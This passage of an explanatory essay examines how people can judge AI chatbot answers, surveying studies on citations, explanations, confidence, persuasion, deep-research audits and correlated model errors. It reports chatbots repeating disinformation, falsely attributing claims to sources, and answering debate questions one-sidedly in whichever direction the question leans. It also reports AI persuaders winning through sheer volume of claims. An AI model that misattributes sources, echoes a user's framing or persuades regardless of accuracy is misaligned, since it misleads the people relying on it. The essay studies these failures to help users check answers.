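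The propaganda test and the election audit can both be right, because NPR judged the conclusion of each answer, whereas the audit counted the sites that chatbots cited. A chatbot can cite a Russian state outlet while explaining that the outlet's story is false. The AI answers in NPR's test cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them.

There was also more good reporting on some subjects than on others. Several news organisations will cover the shelling of a famous monastery, and NewsGuard had already checked all 15 stories. A city council race may have almost no independent coverage, which researchers call a data void. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This may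 partly explain why NPR also found state-aligned sources more often in the answers where Claude failed. Those sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been few others available.

A Russia-linked fake video that appeared on 20 October offers a further test of this explanation. It accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The episode fits the explanation well if the tools did so before anyone had published a correction, but not if corrections were already easy to find.

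Debunking also requires a false claim. The Beacon could promote McCann using only accurate reports of his record, and a chatbot that checked every sentence would find nothing to correct. To notice the problem, the chatbot would have to consider what the site had left out, which means judging how much weight the site deserves.

### Labels and explanations

One remedy is to show readers a rating next to each link. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has shown its scores inside ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google have not built the scores into their products. In NewsGuard's example, an answer about Ukrainian border crossings cited TASS, the Russian state news agency. The extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100 and listed the journalistic standards the agency had violated.

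NewsGuard therefore sells a remedy for the problem that its audit documented. In June, NewsGuard (2026) also launched its own chatbot, which uses only publishers it has approved. This commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so when Novaknown reported on it. NPR's questions about the Beacon's network concerned different sites, but they also led ChatGPT to cite partisan ones about half the time. That partly supports the audit, though not its figure for Gemini.

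A score with a list of violations comes close to a justified reason for weighting one source above another, because a reader can look them up. But the score describes the outlet in general, and TASS, for example, is a poor authority on what happened at a Ukrainian border crossing but a good one on what the Russian government wants people to believe. The extension also adds the score after the chatbot has written its answer, so the reader learns that a source is unreliable but not whether the answer depended on it.

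Chatbots can write a more specific reason themselves. In the propaganda test, someone asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The source of the numbers bears directly on their accuracy, and a reader could check it by tracing where they first appeared. But the warning doesn't prove that the source is why ChatGPT doubted the numbers.

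A chatbot can also get its explanation wrong. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned six paragraphs into its answer that it had found no official confirmation, but by then it had given the reader a false reason to believe the story. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard found a chatbot saying that a site in a Russian disinformation network had "a reputation for accuracy", a phrase that, like "Reid is a leading expert", gives the reader nothing to check.

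## How a user can judge the reliability of a synthesis

The homeowner asked an assistant which engineer to trust and now has to decide whether to trust the assistant, which made a judgement of its own when it recommended Reid. This is the novice/expert problem again, with the assistant as the expert. An owner who couldn't assess the engineers' reasoning isn't much better able to assess a synthesis of it.

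*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that a language model cannot be a source that people trust, rightly or wrongly, because it has no beliefs. But a damp meter has no beliefs either, and a surveyor can still find out how often its readings are right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours defining an authority as someone or something that is much better placed than you to know about a subject, and is able and prepared to help you with it. On that definition, an assistant could be an authority for the homeowner even if every engineer in town knew more.

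Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that people's usual strategies for judging sources run into a new difficulty with chatbots. Goldman's five kinds of evidence for judging experts show some of this difficulty. He counted answering every objection in an expert's favour, but a chatbot will answer any objection within seconds, whether or not it has a good reply. Published test scores can serve as appraisals, another of his kinds of evidence, but they give little evidence about whether a particular synthesis is reliable.

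Interests are harder to identify, since the assistant earns nothing from underpinning, but its training can still bias it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers often train models on people's preferences, and that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. If most developers do this, the bias affects the whole field, and Goldman worried most about that kind of bias.

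Track records look more promising, because a user could test an assistant, unlike Reid, on two hundred old houses in an afternoon. But the test requires the reports and later history of those houses, which few homeowners have, and the developer may replace the model next month. Everyday use is a poor substitute, because it mostly tests the assistant on questions whose answers users soon learn, such as whether a recipe works. The remaining things a user can check are whether other models agree and what evidence the assistant itself displays.

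### What links do to trust

Links are the most familiar evidence of this kind. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed summaries from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The summaries answered nine queries, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Some participants saw a summary without links, and others saw it with links that the researchers had randomly made either valid or invented and broken. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the summary was.

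In one experiment, links raised trust, and bad links raised it as much as good ones. This shows that people gave credit for links without finding out whether they worked. It doesn't show that people believed worse information, because the summaries did not change. The effect varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust seemed to be 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

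That difference is hard to attribute to the citations. Participants saw only a number in brackets until they moved the mouse over it, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. The random citations could have lowered the overall average by 0.27 only if they had lowered ratings of the checked answers by nearly 3 points, and they didn't. Trust also didn't fall on later questions after somebody had checked a random citation. The gap may come from chance differences between the groups. The analysis understates how large those can be because it treats ten ratings from one person like ratings from ten people.

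Even the valid citations in this study came from the researchers, who searched Google for pages relevant to each answer after ChatGPT had written it. A reader who followed such a link might find good support for the answer, but the page had no part in producing it.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Li and Aral measured trust, which can be misplaced. Kim and colleagues measured both reliance and accuracy. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant, Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave some answers with an explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate pages, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

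| What Theta provided | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but even with them, 68% of people accepted a wrong answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked got the answer right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may be because careful people click more.

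Which display works best depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved as they did in the experiment and Theta were right 90% of the time, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90%, because people lose more by rejecting Theta's correct answers than they gain by catching its mistakes. If Theta were right less than about 57% of the time, people would do better with sources alone than with explanations and sources.

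General suspicion therefore doesn't help users much. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, distinguishes between people's ability to tell sound output from unsound and their overall trust in it, and many warnings seem to affect only overall trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people got advice with a standing disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer only implied. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but in general people did not get better at relying on the right answers. Li and Aral likewise found that coloured highlighting lowered trust even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones.

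Contradictions within an explanation seemed to help people spot wrong answers. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is just under half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People answered correctly 30% of the time when they saw a contradictory explanation, and 17% of the time when they saw a consistent explanation for a wrong answer. With only three such questions, the difference could partly reflect the questions themselves. Still, a user can compare an answer with its own figures in a minute, without any expertise.

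A yes-or-no question about Brazil is much simpler than a synthesis. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids to checking an answer: the full document, passages that software had retrieved from it, and an explanation by a language model. The passages and the explanations both made checking faster without reducing accuracy overall, though people given the explanations were worse at noticing errors. For lists and summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with either the passages or the explanations than with the full document. That difference may be due to chance, but one would expect it, because a retrieved passage can confirm that Reid recommended underpinning but not that the summary left out his remark that the cracks might be seasonal.

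### Confidence, length and persuasiveness

Looking for signs of doubt in a model's ordinary explanations may help a user only a little in judging whether its answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, people who had read the ordinary explanations had given the right one the higher probability 59% to 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

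So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did take phrases such as "I am not sure" into account. When the researchers selected the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers did not improve, probably because most of them did not know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

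These are old models, but in general, "I am confident" helps only if the developer has tied the words to something that predicts accuracy. A user can partly test this by asking for probabilities and recording how often the claims prove true. Even if the assistant's 80% claims prove true 80% of the time, the owner might still not know why it preferred Reid.

Persuasiveness is an even worse guide to reliability. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for British policies in online chats, and measured how far their partners' agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no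 better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few groups, that gap alone isn't strong evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. More directly, listeners' suspicion that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05).

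The researchers had told these systems to persuade, whereas the homeowner only wants advice. But an ordinary assistant also writes quickly and at length, and an owner who feels convinced after reading 37 claims about clay soils has learned little about whether they are true. Some of that conviction fades with time. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An owner who is not in a hurry could wait a while after reading a recommendation before hiring a digger.

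### Audits of deep-research tools

For a larger decision, the owner might use a deep-research tool, which runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. The citations don't always support the claims, even when the report looks like the work of a careful analyst. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks. In DRBench, cited pages supported the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so a user who reads that a tool's citations are "94% accurate" should find out what the testers counted.

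*DeepTRACE* (2025) is more relevant to the dispute between Reid and Novak because it includes questions on which people disagree. Depending on the tool, between 54.7% and 94.8% of the answers to debate questions were one-sided. Overconfident wording was less common, at under 20% of answers. A one-sided answer can be right if the evidence is one-sided, but GPT-5's deep-research mode also gave one-sided answers to questions that framed the same debate from opposite sides. The owner can test an assistant for this by asking why the wall needs underpinning and then, in a new conversation, why it can wait. If the assistant argues for whichever side the question suggests, its argument is not evidence for either side.

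*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes to particular steps inside these tools. Some tools use researcher models to search and take notes, and an orchestrator to combine the notes. In one example, a researcher's note cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note but dropped the citation. In another, the final report linked a claim to a survey of central banks, while the researcher's note had attributed it to a different World Bank document. A claim with a bad link may therefore have had a good source at an earlier step. The user should treat the claim as unsupported until somebody finds the source, but not as false.

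### Asking a second model

If two assistants from different companies both recommend Reid, their agreement may give the owner little extra reason to trust the recommendation. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common on the web can reach all of them. Assistants with web search may also find the same pages.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because any two forecasters' errors have the outcome in common. The paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation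 of 25 percentage points, the variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.0625 for each set of forecasts. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors will then be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better measure for multiple-choice questions, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the two best models may be a poor check on each other. Training data may not be the whole cause, since some questions have one wrong answer that tempts nearly everybody, but the cause makes little difference to a user.

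Suppose two assistants are each right about claims like Reid's 80% of the time and, when one is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 60% of the time. They are then both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 12%. If the owner starts at even odds and both assistants say the foundation is sinking, the probability that it is sinking is 0.72/0.84, or about 86%. It would be 80% if the owner had asked only one assistant, and 94% if the two assistants' errors were independent.

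Disagreement between the assistants is more useful. If the second assistant prefers Novak, at least one assistant is wrong, and the owner can ask each what would have to be true for the other to be right. The answers may point to something the owner can check, such as whether the cracks narrow in winter.

### Checking ten citations

Kubsch points out that checking every citation in a long report would repeat much of the work the assistant was meant to save. Checking a random sample takes less time. The user numbers the citations, uses a random number generator to choose ten, and reads each cited page to see whether it supports the claim. Random selection matters because people choosing by eye tend to click on the first links or on whatever surprises them.

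Suppose all ten hold. If a fraction e of the report's citations were bad, the probability of drawing ten good ones would be about (1 − e)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so with 95% confidence the owner can rule out only error rates above about 26%. To rule out anything above 10% takes 29 good citations in a row, and to rule out anything above 5% takes 59. At the failure rate of 11% that researchers found for claims in Google's AI summaries, a sample of ten would come out clean about 31% of the time.

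(These figures are for long reports. If an answer has only twelve citations, the owner might as well read them all.)

If one of ten checks fails, the true error rate could be as high as 39%, so that result is more useful than ten successes for deciding whether to keep checking. It also makes sense to check separately the few claims the recommendation depends on. If Reid's case depends on one soil survey, the owner should read that survey whether or not it is in the random sample.

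Checking a sample of citations, however large, tests only whether the pages say what the report attributes to them. It doesn't test why the report gave Reid's claims more weight than Novak's, or whether it should have. A report could pass the check by quoting Reid accurately five times and Novak accurately once, yet never mention that Novak had measured the cracks and found them closing.

### Exchanging the experts' names

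A user can test the weighting by changing a detail about the experts and asking again. There is some reason to expect the weighting to change. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that an endorsement of an answer influenced models more when the prompt attributed more expertise to the endorser, even when the endorser was wrong. Models that reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

The owner should first write down the recommendation and the reason given for it, and decide what that reason implies. They should then start a new conversation, with memory and web search switched off, and paste in the same reports with one thing swapped.

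| Reason the assistant gave | What to exchange | What the reason implies |
|---|---|---|
| Reid's report explains the cracks better | Only the names | The assistant recommends the same report, now signed by Novak |
| Novak works for the insurer | Only the employers | The assistant moves towards Novak |
| Reid's past diagnoses were right more often | Only the track records | The assistant moves towards Novak |

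If the assistant instead follows Reid's name to the other report, it fails the first test.

A single repetition can mislead, because most assistants choose their words partly at random. An assistant that recommends Reid 70% of the time, regardless of the names, will pick Reid before the exchange and Novak after it in 21% of attempts (0.7 × 0.3) by chance. Asking five times each way is much safer. If the assistant picks Reid all five times before the exchange and Novak all five times after it, chance is a poor explanation, because only one of the 252 ways to arrange five answers of each kind gives that pattern. The owner should also repeat the test with the reports in the opposite order, since order alone changes some models' choices.

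An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret. If the assistant still recommends Reid after the user swaps the employers, it may have ignored them, or other evidence may properly have outweighed them, as could happen in the record-swap experiments. Asking for a probability each time can help, because a fall from 90% to 70% would suggest that the employer had some influence. Changing more than one thing at a time would make any result harder to interpret.

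The test also covers only the last stage of the process. Because the reports are pasted in and search is switched off, it can't reveal that the search engine originally found three pages by Reid's admirers and none by Novak's. The test can also fail with famous experts, because a model may recognise a well-known argument even under the wrong name.

A successful test shows that the reason influenced the assistant, but it doesn't show that the reason is sound, that the assistant gave it the right weight, or that the foundation is sinking. Someone who only wants an opinion on the two reports can avoid part of the problem by replacing the names with "Engineer A" and "Engineer B" from the start, though the assistant then loses any useful information it could have drawn from the names.

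### Answers that show their evidence

All this is a lot of work for a homeowner, but an assistant could do some of it in advance. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that deep-research tools link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, show contradictions, and make checking easy. A log of searches and page visits would not be enough, because it doesn't show which passage supports which claim, or how. The proposal addresses a complaint in *Epistemological Fault Lines* that finished answers without visible conflict or evidence leave users passive. Developers could fix this problem whether or not a model can have beliefs.

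The proposal would help with several of the failures above. The orchestrator could not silently drop a citation if every step had to keep citations attached to their claims. The owner would see that Novak disputes Reid's diagnosis, and in which sentence of his report. But a map of who supports and who contradicts each claim doesn't explain why one side should count for more. To explain that, the record would need to include where each source got its information and what bears on its accuracy.

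Suppose the record gives a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence on whether the foundation is sinking. Reid's inspection has a ratio of 4, Marsh's agreement has a ratio of 1 because she relied on Reid's soil survey, and Novak's dissent has a ratio of 0.5. Ordinary software multiplies these ratios, so even odds that the foundation is sinking become 2:1, a probability of 67%. An engineer who disputes this result can say which ratio is wrong. If the owner learns that Marsh commissioned her own survey, he can change her ratio to 4, which raises the odds to 8:1, or 89%.

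The multiplication would show how the answer was calculated as faithfully as Cooke's weights do, but it wouldn't show how the model chose the numbers. If a model preferred Reid because he is famous and then chose ratios to favour him, the record would be a rationalisation. A developer could make this harder by having one model assess the sources without seeing their conclusions, much as Zhou and colleagues made models choose a trustworthy peer before seeing the new answers. The ratios could still suggest false precision, since nobody knows that Novak's dissent is worth exactly 0.5.

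Whether people would use such a record is a separate question. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a similar idea in data analysis, using citations that let readers see the steps and results behind a claim. With these citations, readers tended to rate correct claims as more accurate than they did with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with either no explanation or the program's code. But data analysis is a favourable case, because a reader who opens the calculation behind an incorrect claim can often see that it gives a different number. The record on Novak would show only that someone had judged his dissent to be worth 0.5.

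*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people differ widely in how they rely on chatbots. In Li and Aral's experiment, broken links raised trust among people who never discovered that they were broken. An elaborate evidence record could also raise trust among users who don't notice its faults, and on a larger scale. Before adopting one, developers should give users some records with a planted fault, such as two copies of one survey entered as independent evidence, and check whether users become less confident in the answer.
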